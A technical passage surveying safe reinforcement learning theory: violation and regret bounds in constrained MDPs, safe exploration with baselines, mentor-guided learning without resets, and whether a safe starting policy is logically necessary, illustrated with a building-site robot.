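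At first the margins of error are so wide that even $\pi^0$ looks unsafe. The learner runs it anyway, because the engineers have said it is safe, until its predicted cost falls below $(\tau + c^0)/2$. The learner can then start to try policies close to $\pi^0$. Reaching this point can take many episodes. Suppose there are 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a margin of $\tau - c^0 = 1$, and $\pi^0$ follows the same route in every episode. Its predicted cost exceeds its true cost by about $10 \times 101\,\beta$, which has to fall below 0.5. If the learner plans for a billion episodes with $\delta = 0.05$, it must first repeat $\pi^0$ about 140 million times.

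OptPess-LP is the algorithm behind the guarantee of zero violation described earlier. Liu and colleagues prove that, with the same probability, its regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left( \frac{H^3}{\tau - c^0}\sqrt{S^3 A K} + \frac{H^5 S^3 A}{\min\{(\tau - c^0)^2,\ \tau - c^0\}} \right),$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal{O}}$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The second term comes from the episodes spent repeating $\pi^0$. The margin appears in the first term because the optimal policy may use the whole budget, in which case the raised costs exclude it for a long time. The proof replaces it with a lottery that runs the optimal policy with some probability and $\pi^0$ otherwise. If the budget is 2 and the predicted costs are 5 and 1.5, the lottery can choose the optimal policy one time in seven. To make up for the reward lost in the other six, the learner needs a large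 bonus $\alpha_r$ for uncertain actions. In the example it is 4,141, and with a margin of 0.1 it would be 40,501.

OptPess-PrimalDual has no policy to fall back on, so it puts a price on cost. In episode $k$ it runs the policy with the highest estimated reward minus $\lambda_k/\eta_k$ times the estimated cost, where $\eta_k = (\tau - c^0)H\sqrt{k}$. It then updates

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \hat C_k + \epsilon_k - \tau\},$$

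where $\hat C_k$ is the estimated cost of the policy it has just chosen. The price rises when this cost exceeds $\tau - \epsilon_k$ and falls when it is lower. It starts at zero, so in the first episode the learner ignores cost altogether. It also estimates costs on the low side, which makes an untried action look cheap until the learner has tried it. All the caution comes from the allowance $\epsilon_k$, which shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$.

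Because the cost estimates are too low, the total excess could grow like $\sqrt{K}$. The allowances also add up to something of order $\sqrt{K}$, and Liu and colleagues choose their size so that they outweigh this growth. What remains is the harm from the early episodes, when the allowance is so large that perhaps no policy can meet the tightened budget. Let $C''$ be the first episode from which $\epsilon_k$ is at most half the margin. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total violation is

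$$\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(V_c^{\pi_k} - \tau\right)\right)_{+} = \mathcal{O}\left( C''(H-\tau) + H^2\sqrt{S^3 A\, C''} \right), \qquad C'' = \tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(\frac{H^4 S^3 A}{(\tau - c^0)^2}\right),$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The bound does not contain $K$, and the leading term of the regret is the same as for OptPess-LP.

However, a bounded total can still be huge. In the example with 10 states, $H^4S^3A$ is $4 \times 10^7$ episodes, each of which may exceed the budget by up to $H - \tau$. Halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes. With the constants and logarithms that Liu and colleagues use for $\epsilon_k$, $C''$ is about 170 billion episodes, or more than 5,000 years at one episode per second. Their comparison table includes earlier algorithms with a violation bound of order $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$. If we ignore constants and logarithms and set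 $\tau = 2$, the constant bound is lower only after about three billion episodes.

The actual harm is probably much smaller than this bound, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The proof assumes the largest possible excess in every early episode, and the weight on estimated cost also rises quickly. After a million episodes in the example, one unit of estimated cost counts for more than 30,000 units of reward, so the learner mostly looks for the policy with the lowest estimated cost and does harm mainly by trying actions whose cost it doesn't know.

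OptPess-PrimalDual also needs some prior knowledge, since someone has to supply $c^0$ without knowing a policy that achieves it. This would be odd for a robot that can park, because engineers who know that parking causes no harm already have a strictly safe policy and could use OptPess-LP. OptPess-PrimalDual makes more sense for a machine that is unsafe when idle, such as an aircraft in flight.

The number of episodes OptPess-LP spends on $\pi^0$ is roughly the same order as $C''$. The safe policy therefore doesn't make learning much faster, but it replaces millions of potentially harmful episodes with millions of safe ones.

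### Safe shifts that cancel unsafe ones

Liu and colleagues sum each episode's cost minus the budget and count a negative total as zero, so episodes below the budget offset episodes above it. Suppose the budget is 2 units of damage per shift, and a robot causes 7 units in each of its first 100 shifts and 1 unit in each of the next 500. The first 100 shifts go over the budget by 500 units in total, and the next 500 stay under it by the same amount, so the total violation is zero.

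Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, object that a car does not repair an earlier crash by avoiding a later one. They add up only the positive differences:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(V_c^{\pi_k} - \tau\right)_{+}.$$

The robot's total is now 500. The change also affects the proof, because the allowances in OptPess-PrimalDual work by letting later amounts below the limit offset earlier amounts above it.

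Stradi and colleagues' algorithm, CV-OPS, keeps this stricter total below a constant. It assumes that a strictly safe policy exists, but it is not given one or told how large a margin is possible. It first ignores reward and searches for a safe policy with two competing learning algorithms. One chooses policies with a low weighted cost, and the other shifts the weight toward whichever constraint those policies violate most. The search stops once the measured costs are further below the budget than estimation errors could explain. A random draw from the policies used so far then becomes the baseline. CV-OPS also computes a cautious estimate of the baseline's margin, which with high probability is at least half of $\rho$, the largest margin that any policy has.

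From then on CV-OPS runs another algorithm, S-OPS, which needs a baseline and, with high probability, stays within the budget in every episode. In effect, the learner accepts a fixed amount of harm to get a baseline. The bound on the search length is proportional to $1/\rho^4$, so halving the largest margin multiplies the bound by 16. Stradi and colleagues note that a search algorithm without a logarithmic term in its regret would make the bound proportional to $1/\rho^2$ instead.

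S-OPS tosses a weighted coin between the baseline and a policy it wants to explore. Suppose an episode can cost at most 10, the budget is 2 and the baseline costs 1. In the first episode the learner uses the baseline with probability $8/9$ and an untested policy otherwise. Even if the untested policy costs the full 10, the expected cost is

$$\tfrac{8}{9} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 10 = 2,$$

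which meets the budget. If the baseline cost 1.9, the learner could try the untested policy only one time in 81.

The best argument for openly accepting limited harm is that a safe baseline makes harm rarer but doesn't rule it out. A learner with such a baseline may cause the maximum damage in one out of nine first episodes, and this still doesn't count as a violation under the theorem.

A small margin also makes some loss of reward unavoidable. Stradi and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's positive violation always grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$, its regret on some problem is at least of order $\sqrt{K}/\rho$. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) distinguishes the problem's margin $\rho$, which the learner doesn't know, from the margin of the learner's starting policy. A poor starting policy can have a tiny margin even on a problem where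 safe behaviour is easy. The paper's algorithm still needs a known strictly safe policy to satisfy the constraints from the first episode.

A constant total also requires some policy that stays below the budget by a margin. If no policy can do better than meet the budget exactly, a simpler algorithm by Stradi and colleagues keeps the positive violation to order $\sqrt{K}$. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses the same stricter count and also proves that the violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

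*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) again uses Lagrange multipliers and allowances, and it limits the positive violation to a constant times powers of $\log K$. Its allowance shrinks only like $k^{-1/6}$, so the learner leaves much more of its budget unused than it would with an allowance that shrinks like $k^{-1/2}$. Over a million episodes, the allowances add up to the order of 100,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The constants are also very large. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a largest margin of 1, the allowance in the published formula falls to half a unit only after roughly $10^{35}$ episodes.

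Cancellation can also distort regret. A policy that breaks the budget may earn more than the best safe policy, and its negative regret then offsets real losses elsewhere. For learners that choose among controllers as circumstances change, *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows that the losses offset in this way are at most the total positive violation divided by the margin. Regret is therefore more reliable when the total positive violation is low.

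Designers can also decide in advance whether the learner should loosen the budget by a fixed amount and tolerate a small excess, or tighten the budget and give up some reward. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses both choices.

### The price of exploring safely

If safe exploration with a baseline took far longer than ordinary exploration, that would be another reason to accept some harm. Huang and colleagues examine this for their reward-free learner, whose final policy has to be within $\epsilon$ of the best for whatever reward it then receives. Total reward and cost are at most 1. Let $\kappa$ be the baseline's margin and $\Delta$ the margin of the safest policy. For a finite MDP with no safety limit on the final policy, the number of exploratory episodes is at most of order

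$$\frac{H S^2 A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right),$$

compared with $HS^2A/\epsilon^2$ for the best known method that ignores safety.

In the example with 10 states, unconstrained exploration to an accuracy of 0.01 takes roughly 40 million episodes. With $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, safe exploration takes about 160 million, and the baseline's small margin accounts for only 1% of them. With $\kappa = 0.001$, the number rises to 16 billion, 400 times as many as unconstrained exploration. The claim in the paper's title that safe exploration needs "nearly no" extra data depends on treating the margins as constants, and is fair when they are large.

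The formula makes sense if the baseline is seen as a way to get started. When $\kappa = 0.1$, the learner can replace the baseline with any policy in one episode out of ten without exceeding the budget on average. Once its model is good enough to identify safer policies, it can use their larger margin instead. If the final policy must also be safe, the term with $\epsilon$ increases by a further factor of $1/\Delta_{\min}^2$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the margins available in both phases.

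Huang and colleagues also study low-rank MDPs, which have very large state spaces with a compact hidden structure. There the learner takes the random actions mentioned earlier with probability $\kappa/6$ at each of two steps. A small margin $\kappa$ makes these actions rare and slows all the learning, so the whole bound contains a factor of $1/\kappa^2$, which is 100 when $\kappa = 0.1$.

### Finding unsafe actions in finite time

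A learner that only has to recognise dangerous actions can manage with far less harm. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, start with a set of actions in which action $a$ causes damage with an unknown probability $\mu_a$ each time. The learner tries the actions and drops each one the first time it causes damage. An unsafe action lasts $1/\mu_a$ uses on average, so the expected number of unsafe uses is at most

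$$\sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}} \frac{1}{\mu_a}.$$

Suppose a learner drops an action after its first accident, and three unsafe actions have accident probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 per use. The learner will use these actions 112 times in total on average, however long the learning lasts, and only three of those uses can cause damage. It never drops a safe action.

The search for the *best* action has no such limit. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) point out in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* that a learner seeking the highest reward must keep returning to inferior actions, and the number of these trials grows without bound, though only logarithmically. When the goal is only to find unsafe actions, a single accident proves that an action can cause damage, so the learner never has to estimate how likely the accident was.

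If the operator tolerates a damage rate of up to $\mu$, one accident is no longer enough to rule out an action. The learner instead drops an action when its record is at least $1/\alpha$ times as likely under a damage rate of $\mu$ as under a lower rate of $\mu - \varepsilon$. With $\mu = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, it uses each unsafe action at most about 146 times on average. It keeps an action with a rate of 5% or less with probability at least 95%, but the theorem gives no guarantee for rates between 5% and 10%. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.09 lowers the limit from 146 uses to about 22, but the 95% guarantee then covers only actions with a rate of 1% or less.

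In an MDP, the damage may come several steps after the mistake. Castellano and colleagues therefore mark a state-action pair as unsafe if it causes damage directly or leads to a state where every action is already marked. The marks spread backward from the accidents. If damage can take up to $L$ steps to appear and every possible transition has probability at least $p$, the expected number of samples needed to find all the unsafe pairs is at most

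$$(L+1)\,\frac{SA}{p}\,\ln(SA+1).$$

With 10 states, 4 actions, $L = 3$ and $p = 0.05$, this comes to about 12,000. The expected number of unsafe samples has the same bound, because the proof counts every sample as unsafe.

The theorem assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state at any time. On the building site, someone would have to put the robot back at the edge of the drop, moving at the right speed, thousands of times. This is a stronger assumption than a daily reset to the gate, and it suits a simulator better than a real machine.

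Castellano and colleagues also tried an episodic version on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle. The robot started each episode in a random state and learned which moves were unsafe over two million episodes. A second learner then used this knowledge to find a route to a goal, and reached it in all 100 test runs at every stage of training they report. An ordinary learner reached the goal in about half of its test runs after 50,000 training episodes. The comparison shows that knowing the dangers helps, but it does not count the two million earlier episodes or the collisions in them.

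### When standing still is dangerous

Some machines become unstable if nobody controls them, so the learner can neither pause nor wait for a reset. Control engineers study a simple version in which the state $x_t$ and command $u_t$ are lists of numbers and

$$x_{t+1} = M x_t + N u_t,$$

with unknown matrices $M$ and $N$. A stabilising controller keeps the state from growing without limit. Without one, the learner has to experiment while the state is already running away.

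*Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020) proves a lower limit on the harm that a learner can cause when it starts without knowledge of the system. For any such learner, there is a noise-free system with $d$ state variables on which its cost is exponential in $d$ after $d/8$ steps, with probability at least $1 - e^{-d/100}$ (over 99% for 500 variables). Choosing commands at random does not help. Yet an engineer who knew the system's matrix $M$ could keep the system under control with the command $u_t = -Mx_t$.

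A simplified example shows why the growth is exponential. At each step, the learner observes how the system acts on one direction of the state, so after $d/8$ steps most directions are still untested. Suppose each step doubles the deviation and turns it in an untested direction, so the learner cannot cancel the movement in advance. A deviation of one centimetre then grows to about 10 metres in 10 steps when $d = 80$, and to about 10 kilometres in 20 steps when $d = 160$.

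A real machine would break long before that, so the harm would not be survivable even if its total were finite. The result concerns the worst system of each size, and a machine with many state variables but only a few unstable directions may be much easier to stabilise. Even a poor stabilising controller keeps the state within limits while the learner experiments.

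## Asking a mentor instead of knowing a safe policy

A limit on total harm doesn't help when a single mistake can be permanent, but a learner without a safe policy can still ask a mentor what to do. An experienced driver can usually say what to do on the patch of ground in front of the robot, even though they couldn't write down what to do on every patch of the building site. The robot then gets safe behavior one state at a time, and only for the states it visits.

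Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, argues that prior knowledge is a modest assumption for any task people can already do. The difficulty is giving that knowledge to the machine. Much of it is intuitive and hard to formalise, so letting the machine ask a person looks more promising than writing a specification.

### Getting through every step

In their 2024 model, Plaut and colleagues confront a learner with $T$ situations in turn. In each one it either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ of action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all the steps is the product of the payoffs, so the regret compared with the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ is

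$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

A product of payoffs can be close to zero even when their average is high. A learner with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has a high average, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about one in 22,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, which is possible because the learner knows $T$ and can be more careful in longer runs. They also require the number of questions to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the learner gradually becomes self-sufficient. The learner never sees the payoffs, since in real life we observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

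In general, no learner can meet both requirements. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. To see why, suppose a learner faces a million situations, spread evenly over 10,000 sections of a line. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to one in 20,000 in the middle. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner identify it in the next. With 1,000 questions, the learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. It therefore takes roughly 450,000 risky steps, with an average risk of one in 40,000 per step, and its chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000.

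The mentor in this example follows a rule with 10,000 unrelated parts, which nobody could learn from 1,000 answers. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For two actions, one measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. The class of rules "brake if the edge is closer than some distance" has VC dimension 1, because no such rule brakes at the farther of two points and drives on at the nearer. With a finite VC dimension, the proof also needs the situations to be *smooth*, meaning that no group of them is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution. If an adversary can choose every situation exactly, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter requirement.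 Even the braking rules don't meet it, because an adversary can keep placing the robot at distances where the earlier answers don't settle whether to brake.

### When to ask and when to act alone

The learner also has to know when an old answer still applies. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

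$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

In a 2025 sequel, Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description that records size as a single number. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart. The learner needs only a way to measure how far the present state is from earlier ones, not the description itself.

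Their algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to propose an action at each step. It then looks for the nearest stored answer in which the mentor chose *the same action*. If that answer is within distance $\epsilon$, the learner acts alone; otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer, and stores it. It also occasionally asks at random, to improve its proposals.

Suppose the building-site robot's state is its distance from the edge, its actions are to drive on or to brake, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5 metres. The mentor has already told it to drive on at 6 metres and to brake at 2 metres.

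| Distance from edge (m) | Proposed action | Nearest answer with that action (m) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | Drive | 6.0 | Robot drives on alone |
| 4.0 | Drive | 6.0 | Robot asks; mentor says drive |
| 3.7 | Drive | 4.0 | Robot drives on alone |
| 2.2 | Drive | 4.0 | Robot asks; mentor says brake |

At 2.2 metres the robot asks the mentor what to do, even though the mentor has already answered at a point only 20 cm away. That answer was to brake, so it doesn't support driving on.

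The robot may have made a mistake by driving on at 3.7 metres, if the mentor would have braked there. Because the mentor chose to drive on at 4 metres, local generalisation implies that driving on at 3.7 metres can be at most $0.3L$ worse than braking. With $L = 0.01$ per metre, that is an extra risk of at most 0.3%. No mistake can add more than $L\epsilon$, which is 0.5% here.

Unlike SafeOpt, this algorithm never uses its constant $L$, but its risk bound still grows in proportion to $L$. If the ground gives way abruptly and the true $L$ is 100 times larger, the bound is also 100 times larger, yet the robot doesn't ask the mentor any more often.

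### From avoiding disaster to earning reward

A learner that avoids disaster may still deliver no loads. The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in a single run through an MDP with irreversible steps and no resets. Plaut and colleagues prove in the sequel that it can. Their proof has three steps, called reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. The numbers below ignore constants and logarithms and assume $L = 1$, a one-dimensional state and $T = 10^8$.

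1. Start with a method that learns the mentor's action after every step, and whose mistakes grow only logarithmically with $T$. Now let it see the answer at a random million of the 100 million steps. It learns from 1% of the steps, so the bound on its mistakes grows by a factor of 100, to about 100 mistakes.
2. Add the rule for asking in unfamiliar states, with $\epsilon = 0.0001$. Each mistake now adds a risk of at most 0.0001, so 100 mistakes add at most 0.01.
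3. An irreversible mistake can lose the reward of every remaining step. The expected loss is therefore at most about $0.01 \times 10^8$, or a million units, which is 0.01 per step.

The third step splits the regret into two parts. The first comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the learner visits. The second, which is harder to handle, comes from visiting worse states than the mentor would have visited. Because the learner never sees payoffs, its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including functions that measure the chance of landing in any given set of states. The learner's chance of landing in such a set must therefore stay close to the mentor's.

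With $n$ state dimensions, the bounds on regret and questions both grow like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

This is always slower than $T$, but barely so when $n$ is large.

| State dimensions | Factor by which $T$ must grow to halve the average loss | Steps until the average loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 64 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 4,096 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 4.2 million | $10^{44}$ |

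At ten steps a second, the steps in the first row would take about four months and those in the second over 3,000 years. By the same formula, with ten dimensions and 100 million steps, the learner can ask the mentor at about 43% of the steps.

The mentor's answers have to cover the state space. If each answer applies across a tenth of the space's width, covering a line takes about ten answers, but covering ten dimensions takes about ten billion. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite state spaces where every mistake is recoverable. So the poor rate seems to come from continuous states, and irreversibility seems to add nothing to the exponent. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recordings of the mentor's past behavior could replace many of the questions.

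The smoothness requirement is a second, less visible weakness. In an MDP, it requires the robot's next state to be fairly unpredictable. If the next position is spread evenly over 2 cm of a 100-metre track, and we measure smoothness against an even spread over the whole track, then $1/\sigma$ is 5,000. The bound contains the factor $d\log T + 1/\sigma$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, so in the example above the limit on the added risk rises from 0.01 to about 50, which is uninformative because the added risk can't exceed 1. A precise robot would need the Littlestone version of the theorem, which doesn't cover the braking rules.

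### Doing better than the mentor

Plaut and colleagues compare their learner only with the mentor, because the mentor's answers are all it has to learn from. Kosoy compares the learner with the best possible policy. Kosoy requires only that the mentor never take an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it take an optimal action with a probability above some small threshold.

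Suppose the robot can reach the depot by a slow road for half a unit of reward, by a fast road for one unit, or across soft ground, where it would sink and be lost. The advisor takes the slow road nine times out of ten and the fast road otherwise, and it never crosses the soft ground. Copying the advisor earns 0.55 units per trip on average. Kosoy's learner delegates to the advisor until it has seen the advisor take the fast road, infers that the road is safe, and takes it every time from then on.

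The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses that each describe both the dynamics and the advisor's habits. It repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible, and delegates to the advisor if not. The advisor's choice is informative either way. If the advisor takes the action, the learner can rule out the hypotheses under which the advisor never would. Delegating forever would be safe but could leave the regret high. Where every action is safe, even an advisor who picks at random meets Kosoy's conditions.

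Kosoy measures the length of the task by the discount factor $\gamma$, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the horizon. The number of delegations grows like the fourth root of the horizon, so a task 16 times as long needs only about twice as many. The regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most a constant times

$$\left(N^6 \ln N \left(\tfrac{1}{q} + A\right)(t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, $A$ the number of actions, $q$ the minimum probability of an optimal action by the advisor, and $t$ a measure of how costly a non-fatal error can be. With $N = 10$, $A = 4$, $q = 0.1$ and $t = 9$, and with the constant set to 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only when the horizon exceeds three trillion steps. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses has to be true.

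Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow far more general environments, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history. Their agent keeps its most probable world-models, adding them in order until their total probability reaches $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It asks when the mentor's reward under the sampled models would exceed the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or when that worst-case reward is zero.

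In the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. But this guarantee, like some others, compares the policies from the states the learner itself reaches, so it could hold even after the agent has fallen into a pit.

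A separate theorem deals with the pit. Take any event $E$ that has never happened, provided that a computer could recognise it within the limits assumed for the world-models. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, although the mentor might. Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model $\mu$. Consider a second model that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever after. $c_E$ is the ratio of the agent's initial belief in this gloomy model to its belief in the true one. Until $E$ happens, both models predict the data equally well, so no experience can rule out the gloomy one. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep it in the set, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or asks.

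This works even if nobody has described or thought of the catastrophe. But the argument applies equally to harmless novelties, so a very pessimistic agent also avoids new shortcuts until the mentor has taken them. The required pessimism can be extreme. With $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, a 99% guarantee needs $\beta = 0.9999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising $w(\mu)$ by letting the mentor act alone at first. They give no rate at which the agent catches up with the mentor, and acknowledge that the agent is tractable only for very simple classes of models.

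### A judge who answers between runs

Mentors who are busy or slow may still be able to review a run afterwards. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) considers a cleaning robot whose owner labels actions as safe or unsafe between runs, and only for states the robot has already seen. The paper's algorithm, SABRE, starts with a class of candidate rules for what is safe, one of which must be correct. It allows a policy only if it is safe under every candidate that fits the labels so far. It uses the allowed policies to reach states where those candidates disagree, then requests labels there.

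SABRE therefore takes no unsafe actions during training, with certainty rather than just high probability, as long as the labels are correct and the class contains the true rule. Steering toward disagreement also reduces the number of labels needed. Tightening the final policy's accuracy from 0.1 to 0.001 roughly triples the bound on labels, while the bound on episodes grows at least a hundredfold.

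Even with the labels, Bennett and colleagues assume a known policy that is safe everywhere, such as not moving, so that the robot always has something safe to do in a state it can't yet judge. The method also relies on resets between episodes.

### Is the mentor a safe policy under another name?

A sceptic could say that the mentor reintroduces the safe baseline policy. In Plaut and colleagues' proofs, the mentor is a fixed rule that assigns an action to every state, so a learner that always asks is running that rule. Cohen and Hutter state that their mentor may be a known safe policy. Bennett and colleagues suggest the converse, that the safe policy could be an expert taking control. Plaut and colleagues correctly write that their learner has no prior knowledge of the environment, but whoever appoints the mentor has to know that the mentor is safe.

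The objection is right about where the safety comes from, but the two assumptions are not equivalent, as the negative theorem of 2024 shows. A robot that stores a perfectly safe policy can consult it without limit, and would pass through all 10,000 sections in the earlier example without risk. A robot that can ask an equally safe mentor only 1,000 questions almost certainly fails. To learn a policy it can run alone, the robot must be able to generalise from a few of the mentor's answers to the rest, and the assumptions about simple policy classes and similar states are meant to make this possible.

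Using a mentor also takes less preparation. Somebody has to program a baseline policy that covers every state the robot might enter, whereas a mentor only has to answer in the states that come up and doesn't need to be able to explain the answers.

The mentor still has to be safe, because the learner inherits the mentor's risks. If the mentor has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per step, even a learner with zero regret will probably not survive 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application at all if no almost always safe mentor exists for it. Kosoy's method is even less tolerant of mistakes, because if the advisor once crosses the soft ground by mistake without harm, the learner concludes that crossing is safe.

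The mentor also has to answer in time. In the models of Plaut, Kosoy, and Cohen and Hutter, help arrives before the next action. If a mentor took two seconds to think, the car from the earlier example would use up its entire stopping distance, so it would need a backup controller to keep it safe until the mentor answered.

Methods differ in what they require the mentor to judge. Plaut and colleagues' learner stays close to where the mentor would have gone, so it mostly asks about situations familiar to the mentor. A learner that aims to outperform its mentor may reach states the mentor rarely visits, so Kosoy requires good advice in every state. Recognising danger can also be harder than avoiding it. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person who would never cause some complicated failure by accident may still not notice when a machine is about to cause it. This is more of a problem for mentors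 who watch and intervene, and for SABRE's labels, than for mentors who only show what they would do.

Even a perfect mentor can't help a learner that doesn't ask. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner measures distances between states perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they call building such a detector a major open problem. If the robot's camera can't tell wet clay from dry, the wet clay looks familiar, and the robot drives on without asking.

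## Whether a safe starting point is logically necessary

Every method so far has started from a safe set, policy, controller or mentor, except the algorithms that accept a limited amount of harm. As Huang and colleagues point out, a learner with no information can't guarantee that it will never violate a safety constraint. The prior knowledge it needs can be a set of plausible models instead of a ready-made policy, as long as at least one policy is safe under all of them.

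### One policy for every plausible model

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of plausible models. A learning algorithm $A$ achieves zero violation with high probability if

$$\mathbb{P}_{m,A}(\text{no violation}) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}.$$

This is possible only if a single *adaptive policy*, one whose actions can depend on everything observed so far, is safe under every plausible model with probability at least $1-\delta$. A learning algorithm chooses each action based on its history, possibly using random numbers, so it is itself an adaptive policy. If it meets the guarantee, it is the required policy. Conversely, if such a policy exists, an algorithm can meet the guarantee by running it, even if the algorithm never learns anything.

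The condition is stronger than requiring every model to have *some* safe policy. In "Heaven or Hell", each model has one safe track, but no policy is safe in both models. By the same reasoning, if two models share no safe first action, any learner fails with probability at least 1/2 under one of them.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that in constrained MDPs the existence of a strictly safe policy doesn't protect a learner that doesn't know which policy it is. Their algorithms achieve zero violation if the learner knows the policy, even if it first has to estimate the policy's costs. Otherwise, they only limit the total violation.

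The common policy may be random. If one of a hundred identical tracks is a trap, a robot that picks a track at random is safe with probability 99% under every model, even though it doesn't know that any particular track is safe. Guarantees that average over a belief, like Moldovan and Abbeel's, are easier to meet, because the policy may fail in models that the learner considers unlikely. If the average failure probability is 1%, the models in which the policy fails more than one time in ten have a combined probability of at most 10%.

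A small enough set of plausible models and a known safe policy are two forms of the same knowledge. With unlimited computing power, an engineer could search for a policy that is safe under every model in the set. The engineer could also start from a policy that someone vouches for and rule out every model under which it would fail. Knowing that a policy is safe therefore means knowing something about the dynamics. For example, if the old delivery route is safe, the ground along it doesn't give way. Luo and Ma describe their setting as having a safe initial policy and no prior knowledge of the dynamics, but the safe policy already provides some.

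### A robot with unknown wiring

Suppose the building-site robot is driving along a narrow embankment. Its position $x$ is its distance from the middle in metres, negative on the left, and it falls if $|x|$ exceeds 1. The ground slopes away on both sides, so without steering the distance grows by 20% per step. Nobody knows whether the mechanic connected the steering the right way round. With a steering command $u$, the next position is

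$$x' = 1.2x + bu,$$

where $b$ is $+1$ if the wiring is correct and $-1$ if it is reversed. There is no noise.

| Position $x$ | Safe commands if $b=+1$ | Safe commands if $b=-1$ | Safe under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.6 to 0.4 | −0.4 to 1.6 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| 0.8 | −1.96 to 0.04 | −0.04 to 1.96 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| 5/6 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 only |
| 1 | −2.2 to −0.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 | None |

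At $x = 0.5$ the robot can try $u = 0.1$. It ends up at 0.7 if the wiring is correct and at 0.5 if it is reversed, so the robot can determine $b$ from a single reading. It can then return to the middle in one step, with $u = -0.84$ in the first case and $u = 0.6$ in the second. At $x = 1$, however, every command is unsafe under at least one of the two models.

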